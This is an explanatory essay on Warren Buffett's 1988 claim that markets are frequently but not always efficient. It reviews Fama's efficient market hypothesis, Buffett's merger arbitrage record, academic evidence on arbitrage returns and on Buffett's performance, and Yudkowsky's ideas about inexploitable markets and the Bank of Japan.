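# "Frequently efficient is not always efficient": Warren Buffett's warning about market efficiency

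## What did Buffett say in 1988, and what theory was he attacking?

Warren Buffett wrote that believers in efficient markets had observed "correctly that the market was frequently efficient" and had then concluded "incorrectly that it was always efficient". He was writing in Berkshire Hathaway's *Chairman's Letter* (1988), his yearly letter to the holding company's shareholders as its chairman. The letter reviews 1988, but he signed it on 28 February 1989, according to the reproduction titled *Warren Buffett's 1988 Shareholder Letter*. Academics had made efficient market theory fashionable in the 1970s, and by his account many professional investors and company managers had embraced it too.

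Buffett was attacking the efficient market hypothesis, which he calls "efficient market theory". It claims that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market by using that information. Buffett accepted that markets are frequently efficient, but he objected to concluding that they are always efficient. The same inference is at issue outside stock-picking, in the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of where institutions fail and in an argument that interest rates would already be high if transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did) were near.

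### The efficient market hypothesis

The hypothesis relies on traders to correct wrong prices. Suppose a share sells for $50 and anyone who reads the company's accounts can see that it is worth $60. People who read the accounts will buy it, pushing the price up until there is nothing left to gain. Traders will likewise sell an overpriced share, pushing its price down. If enough traders act quickly enough, the price has already moved by the time an ordinary investor hears the news.

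The economist Eugene Fama gave the idea its standard form. Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, called a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information, so the word Buffett attacked does stand in the definition. Fama also saw that the definition was too general to test, and he restated it in terms of expected returns. Write Φ for the information available today, *r* for a share's return over the next period, and E(*r* | Φ) for the return that investors should expect, given that information, as fair pay for the share's risk. The excess return is then

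*z* = *r* − E(*r* | Φ)

and in an efficient market the expected value of *z*, given Φ, is zero. In any particular month *z* may be large, because companies surprise people. But no trading rule that uses only the information in Φ can expect to make it positive on average. Hence the corollary that annoyed Buffett, that someone throwing darts at the stock tables can expect to do as well as the best analyst. (Strictly, this holds between portfolios of equal risk, since riskier shares ought to earn more.)

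The strength of the hypothesis depends on what information Φ contains. In the weak form, it contains only past prices, so studying charts is useless. The semi-strong form adds all obviously public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. The strong form adds private knowledge, including what a company's own officers know. In Berkshire Hathaway's letter, Buffett conflates the last two forms. He first describes the theory as saying that prices reflect all public information, which is the semi-strong form, and then as saying that the market "always knew everything", which is the strong form. Hardly anyone believed the strong form. Fama had already reported in 1970 that dealers on the New York Stock Exchange profited from seeing other people's unfilled orders, and that corporate insiders sometimes knew things that prices did not reflect.

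Fama, the theory's best-known author, did not believe that markets were always efficient, so Buffett's sentence describes his view poorly. In his 1970 review, Fama called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis", a benchmark from which tests could measure departures. He did not expect it to be literally true, but thought it a good approximation for most investors. In the 1991 sequel, *Efficient Capital Markets*, he called the extreme version "surely false" because gathering information and trading on it cost money. He found it more sensible to say that prices reflect information up to the point where acting on more of it would cost more than it earned. Buffett's sentence may fit the business-school classrooms he complained about, but he names no professor and quotes no textbook in the letter.

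The hypothesis is also hard to refute even where it is false, because testing it requires a model to supply E(*r* | Φ). Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* illustrates the problem with the question of whether a company's share price should double or triple after it crushes its earnings target. Without a model of the right price, nobody can tell whether the market got it right. Any test of efficiency therefore also tests the model, and a failure may lie in either. This is the joint hypothesis problem. If some class of shares returns 15% a year where the model predicts 10%, investors may have underpriced the shares or the model may have understated their risk, and the returns alone are not enough to tell which.

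The problem prevents critics from inferring inefficiency from a high return alone, and defenders from proving that prices are rational. Fama acknowledged in 1991 that precise conclusions about how efficient markets are would probably remain impossible.

### Why the passage follows a discussion of takeovers

Buffett's attack on the theory comes directly after a long section on arbitrage, which he says makes the theory relevant. Arbitrage once meant buying and selling the same thing in two markets at the same moment. His example is Royal Dutch stock, which traded in guilders in Amsterdam, pounds in London and dollars in New York, so a trader could profit from any small difference in price. After the First World War, the word also came to cover what Buffett did, which was to buy shares in a company after someone announced a takeover or similar event, to profit if it went through. This is now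 usually called merger arbitrage. Buffett expected to make money whatever the stock market did in the meantime. The main risk was that the event would not happen.

Some of these deals carried very little risk. In 1954, when Buffett was 24 and working in New York for the investment firm Graham-Newman, a cocoa shortage drove the price of beans to over 60 cents a pound, up from 5 cents in 1941. Rockwood & Co., a Brooklyn chocolate company, wanted to unload its beans without paying nearly 50% tax on the gain. A provision of the new tax code let it avoid the tax by giving the beans to shareholders, so it offered 80 pounds of beans for each share. For several weeks Buffett bought shares, exchanged them for warehouse receipts and sold beans, with subway fares as his only expense.

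Deals like these are a good test of the semi-strong form because everything the arbitrageur acts on is public. Buffett says that he ignored rumours, never tried to guess the next target, and just read the newspapers and thought about a few big propositions. The payoff is also more definite than an ordinary share's, because the bidder has named a price and often a date. If the semi-strong form always held, the gap between the market price and the offer would be fair compensation for waiting and for the risk that the deal would collapse, and nobody could expect to earn more. Berkshire made about $78 million before tax in 1988 on an average of about $147 million invested in arbitrage, a result Buffett called unusually large.

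To judge a deal, he wrote, an investor must answer four questions:

1. How likely is the promised event to occur?
2. How long will the money be tied up?
3. What is the chance of something better, such as a competing bid?
4. What happens if the event falls through?

His worked example is Arcata Corp., a printing and forest products company. On 28 September 1981 its directors agreed in principle to sell it to Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR), a firm that bought companies largely with borrowed money. Arcata was also disputing how much the US government owed it for 10,700 acres of timber, mostly old-growth redwood, taken in 1978 to enlarge a national park. The government had paid $97.9 million, which Arcata thought grossly inadequate, and Arcata also wanted a much higher rate of interest. Because nobody knew how much more the government would pay, KKR offered $37.00 a share plus two-thirds of any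 further payment for the redwoods.

KKR's offer depended on "satisfactory financing", which made it easy to withdraw, but the firm had a good record of closing its deals. Arcata's directors had been looking for a buyer for some time, and if KKR withdrew, they would probably find another, perhaps at a lower price. The money was due in January 1982. Buffett valued the redwood claim at "somewhere between zero and a whole lot".

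Berkshire began buying on 30 September at around $33.50 and within eight weeks owned about 400,000 shares, 5% of the company. If everything went perfectly, it would gain $3.50 a share, or roughly 10%, in three or four months, which works out at about 40% a year.

Word of a delay came in December. The two sides signed a definitive agreement on 4 January, and Berkshire, encouraged, bought more shares at about $38, which took its holding to 655,000. That price was above the $37.00 in cash, so the later purchases made sense only as a bet on the redwoods. In late February the lenders took a second look at the financing because of the slump in housing. On 12 March KKR said that the deal no longer worked and cut its offer to $33.50, then raised it to $35.00 two days later. The directors refused and accepted another group's offer of $37.50 plus half of any redwood money. That group paid on 4 June.

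Berkshire received $24.6 million for shares that had cost $22.9 million, a return of about 15% a year over an average holding period of nearly six months. The redwood money arrived much later. In 1987 a judge upheld findings that would have brought Arcata about $600 million, but the government appealed, and the parties settled in 1988 for $519 million. Berkshire received about $19.3 million of that, with some $800,000 still to come.

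Saying that $33.50 was too low means disagreeing with the market about the chance that the sale would succeed. The letter gives no figure for the share price if the sale had collapsed, so we can assume $25 and leave out the redwoods. A buyer who wanted no reward for waiting or for risk would then pay $33.50 if he put the chance of success at 71%, because 0.71 × $37 + 0.29 × $25 comes to about $33.50. An investor who put the chance at 90% would value the same share at $35.80 and buy. One completed sale cannot show which of them had the better estimate. Real buyers also want some reward for risk, so part of the gap between $33.50 and $35.80 may have been fair compensation for it. This is a small example of the joint hypothesis problem.

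The redwoods make Arcata even weaker evidence of skill. They brought in about eleven times as much as the gain on the shares, and they were the one part of the deal that Buffett had not tried to value. He called Arcata one of his "more serendipitous" experiences, which seems right. The story does illustrate his method well, particularly the fourth question, because the deal he had bought into failed and a second buyer turned up, as he had thought likely.

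### Three different claims

Buffett's sentence distinguishes the claim that prices are usually right from the claim that they are always right. People arguing about beating the market tend to rely on a third, unstated claim, that a given investor can tell when prices are wrong.

People easily slip from "usually" to "always" because a small sample often contains no exceptions. Suppose the market has priced 95 of 100 announced takeovers correctly. Someone who picks five at random and studies them closely has about a 77% chance of finding no error. Most people who check this way will be reassured, and their reports will add up as support for the theory even though five of the prices are wrong. Those reports are real evidence that the market is frequently efficient, but they don't show that it always is.

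If five of the 100 prices are wrong, an investor still doesn't know which five, or whether they are too high or too low, so this knowledge doesn't help someone who buys at random. Even an error that researchers have found may not be profitable. Fama's 1970 review described a slight tendency for a share's daily price changes to follow one another in the same direction, which strictly speaking contradicts the simplest version of the theory. A trading rule based on this tendency could make money on paper, but it required so many trades that even the minimum fees paid by floor traders on the exchange would have wiped out the profit. (Yudkowsky later used the word "inexploitable" for markets where prices are wrong but someone who knows it can't profit.) Fama also noted that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently make better judgments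 of the information than those reflected in the price. Thinking a price is wrong is not enough, since everyone on one side of a trade may think so.

In a newspaper column, *A fortune built on defying the pull of theory*, the economist John Kay quoted Buffett's sentence and said the theory's advocates "confuse a tendency with a law". He explained the mistake with an old joke. An economist's wife points to a $10 bill on the pavement, and he tells her not to be silly, because if there were one, someone would already have picked it up. Kay agrees that there are very few $10 bills on pavements and that looking for them is no way to make a living. But there are so few because people pick them up, and if everybody reasoned like the economist, the bills would stay there. Buffett makes the same point as an investor who benefits when others don't look. He suggests that investors like himself should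 endow professorships to keep the theory taught, since it helps to have opponents who think it useless to try.

Kay calls the hypothesis "90 per cent true", using the figure loosely, and warns that people who ignore it will lose money. He concludes that people put more effort into searching for the remaining 10 per cent than the returns justify, and that only a very few skilled searchers do well out of it.

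Buffett was nearly as cautious, which people who quote only the famous sentence tend to miss. A few paragraphs later in Berkshire Hathaway's letter, he describes the market as "reasonably efficient much of the time" and adds that for every arbitrage opportunity he and his predecessors had taken, they had passed over many more that seemed properly priced. He warned that investing in arbitrage as a category was no better than picking stocks by throwing darts. He also admitted that arbitrageurs had lately needed no special talent, because bids kept rising and regulators almost never objected. Although he had just had an excellent year, he expected to stay largely out of arbitrage in 1989, partly because he was short of cash and partly because he thought buyers and lenders had become reckless.

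Buffett also said he had no opinion, and never would have one, on where the stock market, interest rates or business activity would be a year later. He still distrusted long-term bonds, because he thought governments and voters had too many priorities ahead of a stable currency. He made an exception for the bonds of a troubled power supplier in Washington State, which he had bought at after-tax yields of around 17% while their credit ratings were suspended. He hoped to find another "large stigmatized issue" that the market had misjudged as badly.

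So Buffett claimed that he could recognise some wrong prices, of kinds he understood, and that he left the rest alone. Finding an error in other people's logic did not show that he had this ability. His evidence for it was his results, chiefly a 63-year record of arbitrage at three firms.

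## Does the evidence bear him out?

Fama never believed the "always" in his own definition. Michael Jensen, an economist at the University of Rochester, sounded more certain in 1978, when he wrote that there was "no other proposition in economics which has more solid empirical evidence supporting it", but his article was about evidence against the theory. Fama credits that article with the milder version of the hypothesis that he came to find more sensible. In an earlier study of mutual funds, which Fama quoted in 1970, Jensen had said that his results did not show the strong form holding "for all investors and for all time".

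Buffett's complaint describes academic opinion better. In *Can you beat the stock market?*, a survey for Fortune magazine, Loomis (1983) reported that business schools considered market efficiency settled. Jensen himself worried that soon "no graduate student would dare send off a paper criticizing the hypothesis".

Buffett was less fair in writing that the theory's proponents never seemed interested in discordant evidence like his, because professors had discovered much of the evidence that didn't fit the theory. Kenneth French of the University of Chicago found that American shares tended to fall on Mondays from 1953 to 1977. According to Loomis, buying the S&P 500 (an index of 500 large American companies) at Monday's close and selling at Friday's would have earned 13.4% a year before trading costs, against 5.5% for the index. Rex Thompson of the University of British Columbia studied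 closed-end funds, whose own shares often sell for less than the investments they hold. An investor who bought the discounted funds over the 32 years from 1940 would have earned an excess return of over 4% a year. Thompson suspected that he had measured risk badly, and most of his colleagues reacted to such findings the same way. That is a reasonable response to the joint hypothesis problem, but if researchers always respond that way, no evidence can count against the theory.

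Six years before the letter, the economist Lawrence Summers had drawn a more radical conclusion. His paper *Do We Really Know That Financial Markets Are Efficient?* (1982) showed that the usual tests could hardly have detected large errors in prices. If prices typically strayed about 30% from true value and the market took three years to correct half of any error, gains would tend to precede losses. But the correlation between one month's return and the next would be only −0.008, and with 50 years of data, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.04 in either direction. A researcher would need just over 5,000 years of data to have an even chance of detecting the pattern.

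Summers showed that the tests would probably have given the same results if prices were this wrong, but he did not show that prices were. His result is not very encouraging for stock-pickers either, since they must find any errors in the same noisy data.

### Why prices cannot be perfect

Theory also gives a reason why markets cannot always be efficient. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that no one would pay for research if prices already reflected everything it could reveal.

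In their model, part of a share's return is knowable to anyone who pays a cost *c*, and nobody can foresee the rest. Traders who pay will buy on good news, which raises the price, so other traders can infer some of the news from the price for free. They can't infer all of it, because the price also moves with random changes in the supply of shares. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and paying becomes less worthwhile. The market settles when both groups do equally well, which happens when

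Var(return | price) / Var(return | research) = *e*^(2*ac*)

Here Var is the uncertainty a trader still faces, measured as a variance, and *a* measures how much traders dislike risk. The ratio is 1 if research is free, in which case the price reveals everything, and above 1 if research costs anything. With *ac* = 0.05, for example, someone who only watches the price faces about 10% more variance than someone who did the research.

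Without the random supply changes, the model has no equilibrium. The price would reveal everything the research found, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody paid, the price would reflect no research, and the first trader to pay for some would profit.

Grossman and Stiglitz support Buffett's claim that the market is not always efficient. But in their model, traders who pay for research end up no better off, after that cost, than those who don't, so the model doesn't show that anyone can beat the market. To come out ahead, an investor must do research better or more cheaply than the traders who set the price.

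### Sixty-three years of arbitrage

Buffett's evidence that he could do this was his arbitrage record. While working at Graham-Newman, the firm of his teacher Benjamin Graham, he calculated that its arbitrage had returned an average of 20% a year without borrowing from 1926 to 1956. He then applied Graham's principles at Buffett Partnership and Berkshire. He put the average for 1956 to 1988 at "well over 20%", though he had not calculated it exactly. The stock market returned just under 10% a year over the 63 years. An investment of $1,000 would have grown to $405,000 at that rate and to $97 million at 20%.

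He gave four reasons for thinking this a fair test:

1. The three firms traded hundreds of different securities.
2. A few lucky deals did not account for the results.
3. The firms acted on highly publicised events, without digging for obscure facts.
4. The arbitrage deals formed a clearly identified group, which nobody had picked with hindsight.

These are good conditions. The first two guard against luck, the third makes this a test of the semi-strong form, and the fourth stops an investor from leaving out his failures. But the fourth covers only the choice of deals, not the choice of firms. Buffett worked for or ran all three firms, rather than choosing them at random from those practising arbitrage in 1926. Arbitrageurs who went bankrupt in 1931, for example, had no 63-year record to report, and people read Buffett's letters because he had become very rich.

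The second condition also fits Berkshire rather loosely. Buffett wrote that Berkshire took part in only a few deals a year, usually very large ones, while most arbitrageurs might hold 50 or more, so a single deal could greatly change Berkshire's result for the year. The RJR Nabisco takeover alone brought it $64 million before tax, most of a normal year's arbitrage profit even by the standards of 1988.

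The arithmetic has a problem too, because returns that average 20% need not compound at 20%. Someone who gains 60% one year and loses 20% the next has averaged 20%, but $100 has become $128 after two years, which is growth of about 13% a year. Over 63 years the difference is enormous:

| Yearly returns | Average | Compound rate | $1,000 after 63 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | $97 million |
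| Alternating +30% and +10% | 20% | 19.6% | about $78 million |
| Alternating +60% and −20% | 20% | 13.1% | about $2.4 million |
| The market, on Buffett's figure | – | just under 10% | $405,000 |

Buffett did not say which kind of average he meant. Returns from arbitrage are usually steadier than those in the third row, so the true figure may well be closer to $97 million than $2.4 million. Even $2.4 million is about six times what the market earned. But the calculation also assumes that the firms could reinvest every dollar at the same rate and that no money sat idle between deals.

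### What independent studies found

Estimates of arbitrage returns can be far too high if they ignore the time money sits idle between deals. In December 1996 Zycon Corporation agreed to sell itself for $16.25 a share, and three days later a rival bid $18. Someone who bought a day after the first bid made 9.5% in three days, or 1,903% a year if such deals were always available. Mitchell and Pulvino (2001), in *Characteristics of Risk and Return in Risk Arbitrage*, use this example to explain why some earlier studies had reported excess returns of over 100% a year. They instead calculated a portfolio's monthly returns, using 4,750 mergers from 1963 to 1998, without trying to predict which would succeed.

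Before trading costs, the portfolio earned an excess return of 10.3% a year. Commissions, the effect of its own trades on prices and the practical limits that funds face reduced this to 4%. That is much less than Buffett's ten-point lead over the market, though the figures aren't strictly comparable, since his isn't adjusted for risk and the portfolio's comes from buying without judgment.

They also found that the portfolio's returns had almost nothing to do with the stock market when it was flat or rising. But in months when the market fell by 4% or more, the portfolio tended to fall about half as far, probably because buyers back out when share prices collapse. Merger arbitrage is a bit like selling insurance against a crash, with small steady premiums and an occasional large claim. Decades earlier, in his *Second Annual Letter to Limited Partners*, Buffett had repeated his view that even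 a full-scale bear market should not substantially hurt his "work-outs", as he then called such deals. This may have been true of the deals he chose, but it wasn't true of mergers generally.

The 4% remained after Mitchell and Pulvino had allowed for this risk, which is a problem for both sides. A strong believer in efficiency has to explain it by some other service the arbitrageur performs, such as giving shareholders a ready buyer when they want to sell. Buffett's warning about darts looks too gloomy, since indiscriminate buying seems to have done somewhat better over 35 years than he suggested.

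It may not have stayed that way. In *The Shrinking Merger Arbitrage Spread*, Jetley and Ji (2010) examined 2,182 American deals from 1990 to 2007. They measured the spread, the percentage by which the offer exceeds the target's share price, on the day after each announcement. For deals that succeeded, the median spread fell from 6.39% in 1990–1995 to 4.62% in 1996–2001 and 1.91% in 2002–2007. Meanwhile, the money in merger arbitrage hedge funds grew from $233 million to $28 billion, and the funds' excess return in 2002–2007 was nearly five percentage points a year lower than before. Cheaper trading and changes in risk explain part of the decline, but one would also expect a decline if investors had noticed easy profits and traded to capture them.

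In their master's thesis, *Merger Arbitrage in the American Stock Market*, Selléus and Grøn (2018) still found excess returns of 4% to 8% a year across 4,462 mergers from 1998 to 2017. But spreads were still wide at the start of that period, so returns could have declined during it despite the good average.

### Luck, leverage and cheap shares

None of this settles whether Buffett was skilled or lucky. William Sharpe, a Stanford professor and author of a textbook endorsing the theory, once called him "a five-sigma event". As Loomis explains, that would mean a record five standard deviations above average, which has about one chance in 3.5 million of arising by luck. Nobody meant the number literally, but anyone who attributes his record to luck alone has to argue about how exceptional it was. Among 10,000 investors without skill, we should expect about 13 to have records at least three standard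 deviations above average, and would almost certainly see none at five.

Buffett addressed the luck objection in a 1984 speech at Columbia University, "The Superinvestors of Graham-and-Doddsville", at an event where Jensen argued the other side. He imagined 225 million Americans each betting a dollar on a daily coin flip, with the losers dropping out and the winners staking everything again. After 20 days, about 215 people would have turned a dollar into more than a million, and some would be writing books about their technique. Orangutans would do just as well, he said, but if 40 of the winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, you would look for a cause there, such as their diet.

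He then presented nine successful investment records, most of them by people who had studied or worked with Graham or been influenced by him. Their shared background mattered to his argument because luck should scatter winners at random. He insisted that he had not picked them with hindsight, as The Reformed Broker's *That time Buffett smashed the Efficient Market Hypothesis* recounts.

This is a clever reply, but it depends on knowing who else had learned from Graham. The audience didn't know this, and had to trust Buffett's word that he had spotted these investors early. The nine records were also less independent than they looked. Buffett stressed that the investors mostly owned different shares, but they all looked for cheap ones. If cheap shares as a group did well in those decades, whether because the market had mispriced them or because they were riskier, all nine investors would have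 done well.

Andrea Frazzini, David Kabiller and Lasse Heje Pedersen tested an explanation of this kind in *Buffett's Alpha* (2018). They worked with AQR, an investment firm that sells strategies based on such traits. From 1976 to early 2017, Berkshire's shares returned 18.6% a year more than Treasury bills, compared with 7.5% for the market. The researchers found that Berkshire held about $1.70 of investments for every dollar of its shareholders' money, and financed much of the rest cheaply with insurance premiums not yet paid out in claims. The shares it held also tended to be cheap, safe and of high quality, meaning that the companies were profitable and stable. Once they allowed for how well shares with these traits had done in general, the remaining excess return was too small to distinguish from zero.

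Buffett still showed skill. He had been buying such shares for decades, with borrowed money and through some terrible years, before researchers worked out most of these traits. Berkshire Hathaway reports that its book value per share grew by 11.0% in 1967, while the S&P 500 returned 30.9%. The paper does show that his success required no mysterious gift. Whether that success counts against market efficiency depends on why safe, profitable companies were such good investments. He was right about the market if investors had simply neglected these companies, but if the companies carried a hidden risk, his returns were payment for bearing it.

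The best way to avoid hindsight bias is to choose the investor first and then track the results. Anyone who read about Buffett in 1983 or 1984 could have done that. The Reformed Broker reports that Berkshire's book value grew by 18% a year from 1985 to 2012, 7.4 percentage points more than the S&P 500. The comparison is imperfect because book value is an accounting figure, not a shareholder's return. Still, it is hard to explain 28 more years of success as the result of picking a winner in hindsight.

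### Why Buffett recommends index funds

Most professionals have done much worse. Jensen's study, as Fama describes it, followed 115 mutual funds from 1955 to 1964 and compared each with an equally risky mixture of the market and a riskless asset. After all costs, 89 of the 115 fell short, and their investors ended the ten years with about 15% less on average than the mixture would have given them. When Jensen added back all expenses, including estimated brokerage commissions, the funds did about as well on average as the mixture.

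The pattern has lasted. S&P Dow Jones Indices found that 65% of actively managed funds investing in large American companies trailed the S&P 500 in 2024. Over the 15 years through 2024, it found no category of American share funds in which most managers beat their index. Berkshire itself has struggled to keep up. A thousand dollars invested in its shares at the end of 2014 grew to about $3,000 in ten years, compared with about $3,400 in the S&P 500 with dividends reinvested. Buffett anticipated this in his 1988 letter, where he called Berkshire's growing capital its major problem.

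For decades Buffett has told most people to buy a cheap index fund, which holds every share in an index. In his letter for 2013 he said he had left instructions for 90% of the cash bequeathed to his wife to go into a low-cost S&P 500 fund, and the rest into short-term government bonds. He also bet publicly that such a fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over the ten years from 2008. It gained 125.8%, while the best of the five funds of hedge funds his opponent chose gained 87.7%.

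His argument for this doesn't depend on prices being right, so it doesn't require him to agree with the professors. Suppose that shares return 8% in some year and that index funds costing 0.1% own half of them. Investors in those funds get 7.9%. Everyone else owns the other half of the same shares, so as a group they also earn 8% before costs, and if they pay 1% for advice and trading, they keep 7%. This holds however badly the market has priced individual companies, because one active investor's gain from a wrong price is another's loss.

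So someone can believe that market prices are sometimes wrong and still expect to lose by looking for the errors. In his letter for 2016, Buffett wrote that some skilled people would probably beat the S&P 500 over long periods, but that in his lifetime he had identified early on only ten or so professionals he expected to do it. Loomis had made the same point in 1983, accepting that superior investors exist but warning readers not to assume that they and their brokers were among them. The advice could not work for everybody, though, because if every investor bought the index, nobody would pay for research, and prices would drift until research was worth paying for again.

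## How can one tell where a market is likely to be wrong?

An investor who hopes to beat an index fund needs to know which prices are wrong, and it would help to know where errors are likely to last. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky, who works on artificial intelligence and decision theory, proposed supposing that an error exists and asking who could notice it, whether they would gain by fixing it, and whether anyone could stop them.

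In the opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), he applies this to the shares of large companies, whose prices he considers the best estimates that civilisation produces. He gives several reasons:

- Trading firms offer very large sums to clever people, including physicists, and pay them more if they beat a benchmark.
- These people have enormous computers and data sets, and they soon find out whether they were right.
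- Anyone who finds a systematic error of even 1% can make a fortune, and the trades that make the fortune also correct the price.
- Thousands of traders can act on their own judgment, and nobody has a veto.

His claim covers only the prices of heavily traded shares relative to one another over a few months. He says "relative" because employers judge stock traders against the stock market, so traders have less reason to ask whether shares as a whole cost too much compared with bonds. He limits the claim to the near term because traders learn slowly from forecasts that take decades to test.

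Within that area Yudkowsky defers to the market more than Buffett does. He says that neither he nor his reader can predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares over the next two months. If he thought he had found a profitable error in that price, he would sooner doubt his own reasoning, as he would if he saw a $20 bill that had lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station. Buffett backed his own judgment against the price of Arcata, although that stock was less closely followed than Microsoft. The evidence on merger arbitrage falls between their positions. Mitchell and Pulvino found a 4% excess return, which is more than one would expect on Yudkowsky's view, but the spreads then shrank as more money came in, as one would expect on his view.

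### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

Yudkowsky uses "efficient" much as Fama did, to describe a price whose average change you can't predict from what you know. Suppose a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying put. The expected gain and the expected loss are both $3, so you can't expect to profit from buying or selling. Efficiency in this sense depends on what you know, so Microsoft's share price can be efficient for you but not for someone who has seen next week's earnings.

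Yudkowsky's example of an inexploitable market, where knowing that prices are wrong brings no profit, is housing. A trader who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. Nobody can do that with a house. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 fools who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect the local oil business to collapse. The fools bid against one another until half of them give up. The managers are right, but they can only decline to buy, which isn't enough to bring prices down.

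When prices in such a market are wrong, they are usually too high. Any investor can buy a house that is obviously too cheap, so bargains disappear while overpriced houses remain. A buyer with no special expertise therefore has good reason to check a house's price for himself.

Fees and rules can also keep a price wrong. During the 2016 American presidential election, the betting site PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60% while its larger rival Betfair put it at 80%. Someone could have bet on Clinton at PredictIt for 60 cents and on Donald Trump at Betfair for 20 cents, and collected a dollar whichever won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals, and capped each bet at $850. Yudkowsky worked out that after tax he could expect to make about $30 from betting on Clinton there, and didn't bet. Economists call such obstacles limits to arbitrage.

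His third term, adequate, applies outside markets. A medical system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it already uses every well-known way of doing so. He doubts that medical research generally meets such standards, because a project needs both a researcher and a funder. If researchers want citations and funders want prestige, a cheap treatment that brings neither may go untested for years. A public-spirited researcher can't fix this without a funder who shares the same aims.

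Yudkowsky acted on this view. His wife had severe winter depression, which a standard lightbox had not relieved, so he put up 130 LED bulbs at a cost of about $600. He could find no published study of the idea, but didn't take this as evidence that it wouldn't work. She improved greatly. One patient without a comparison proves little about the treatment, and Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. But it was cheap to try, so he didn't need to be sure the doctors had missed something.

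### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's most ambitious example is Japanese monetary policy. He had written in a draft of an earlier paper that Japan was a poor guide to growth in advanced economies, because its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend he calls John asked how he could know this. Japan's slump had other possible causes, such as a shrinking and ageing population, the low share of women in work, and heavy regulation. Yudkowsky is not an economist, but he had read economics bloggers, particularly Scott Sumner, and concluded that they were right and that the bank's mistake was costing trillions of dollars.

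Yudkowsky thought so large a mistake could last even with so many people able to see it. A trader who understood the mistake couldn't profit by selling Japanese shares short, because other traders understood it too and the shares were already cheap. Selling them wouldn't have changed the policy either. Only the bank could do that, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. The government had pressed the bank to change course, and the bank had refused. So Japanese share prices could be efficient even if Japanese monetary policy was terrible.

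In 2013, under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, the bank changed course and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky wrote that real GDP (the economy's output adjusted for inflation) immediately grew by 2.3%, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP". He took this as a measure of how much the shortage of money had been holding Japan back.

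The figures don't support him. Matthew Barnett checked them in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in the trend of either GDP or unemployment after Kuroda arrived. The bank did not meet its 2% inflation target for any sustained period until at least 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but Barnett attributed that to a rise in sales tax.

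Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had offered the case as proof that he could know better than the experts, and had misread the result. Barnett did not think the bank had been wrong to print money. Some readers replied that the theory had never been properly tested, because the policy barely raised inflation, which was not what the bank's critics had wanted. Barnett answered that even partly correcting a multi-trillion-dollar mistake should have produced a noticeable improvement. Sumner replied that he thought the new policy had helped and that a slower-growing workforce had hidden some of the benefit, but he called "trillions of dollars" excessive.

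The bank later estimated in a 2024 review that the stimulus had raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% on average, Leika Kihara of Reuters reported. Japan's economy was worth about $5 trillion in 2013, so this comes to roughly $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or somewhat less than a trillion dollars over a decade. That is a lot of money to forgo, though a central bank is hardly a neutral judge of its own policy, and a bolder policy might have done more.

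John's explanation has also held up fairly well. *The Wealth of Working Nations*, by Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, compares output per working-age adult, which removes much of the effect of ageing. By that measure, Japan grew by 31.9% from 1998 to 2019, slightly more than the United States, which grew by 29.5%. In *Japan is not doing well*, on The Money Illusion, Sumner objects to the starting date because Japan was in a slump in 1998, and any country's growth looks better when measured from a low point. Between 1991 and 1998, the American economy had grown by 29% and Japan's by only about 7%. He blames that gap on weak demand, which a shortage of money would cause.

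Yudkowsky's argument about incentives still holds. If nobody gains by correcting an institution, its reputation alone is weak evidence that it is right. But as he says himself, weak incentives only make a mistake possible, and he would not have been surprised to find the bank competent. To conclude that it was wrong by trillions, he had to choose the right bloggers, understand them and then read the results correctly. He seems to have chosen reasonably well but still misjudged the size of the mistake and the evidence for it.

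### Single shares and the whole market

Yudkowsky's restriction to relative prices matches an older idea from the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought markets price individual stocks better than they price the stock market as a whole. He called this "micro efficiency" and "macro inefficiency". He expected traders to correct errors in the prices of individual stocks, but believed the whole market could drift above or below its proper value in "long waves".

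The difference makes sense given how traders bet. Someone who thinks one bank's shares are too expensive can sell them short and buy another bank's, so that a general rise or fall in bank shares hardly affects the bet. Someone who thinks all shares are too expensive has no such close substitute to buy, and may have to wait ten years to be proved right, which is longer than most clients or lenders will wait.

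Jung and Shiller (2002), in *One Simple Test of Samuelson's Dictum for the Stock Market*, looked at what share prices implied about future dividends. In the simplest model of an efficient market,

*D*/*P* = *r* − *g*

where *D* is the yearly dividend, *P* is the share price, *r* is the return investors require and *g* is the dividend growth they expect, measured against the price. If *r* stays constant, investors accept a low dividend today only because they expect it to grow. Low values of *D*/*P* should therefore come before high growth, and a graph of growth against *D*/*P* should have a slope of −1.

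Only 49 American companies had complete records from 1926 to 2001. Over ten-year periods, 42 of them had a negative slope, as the theory predicts, which means that dividends tended to grow faster after a company's shares looked expensive compared with its dividends. With all the companies' records pooled, the slope was −0.59 over ten years and −0.71 over 25. For a single portfolio of all 49, the slope was positive, at +0.34 over ten years and +0.70 over 25, so faster dividend growth did not follow when the shares as a group looked expensive.

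The result fits Samuelson's view, but it is not very strong evidence. Companies that last 75 years are unusual, and 75 years contain only three separate 25-year periods. Some of the success with single companies also came from easy cases. In 1931 Schlumberger's dividend was 40% of its share price, because the price had collapsed and the company hadn't yet cut the dividend. It paid nothing the next year. The test also faces the joint hypothesis problem, because it assumes a constant *r*. If investors demand higher returns in frightening times, the whole market can be cheap without being mispriced.

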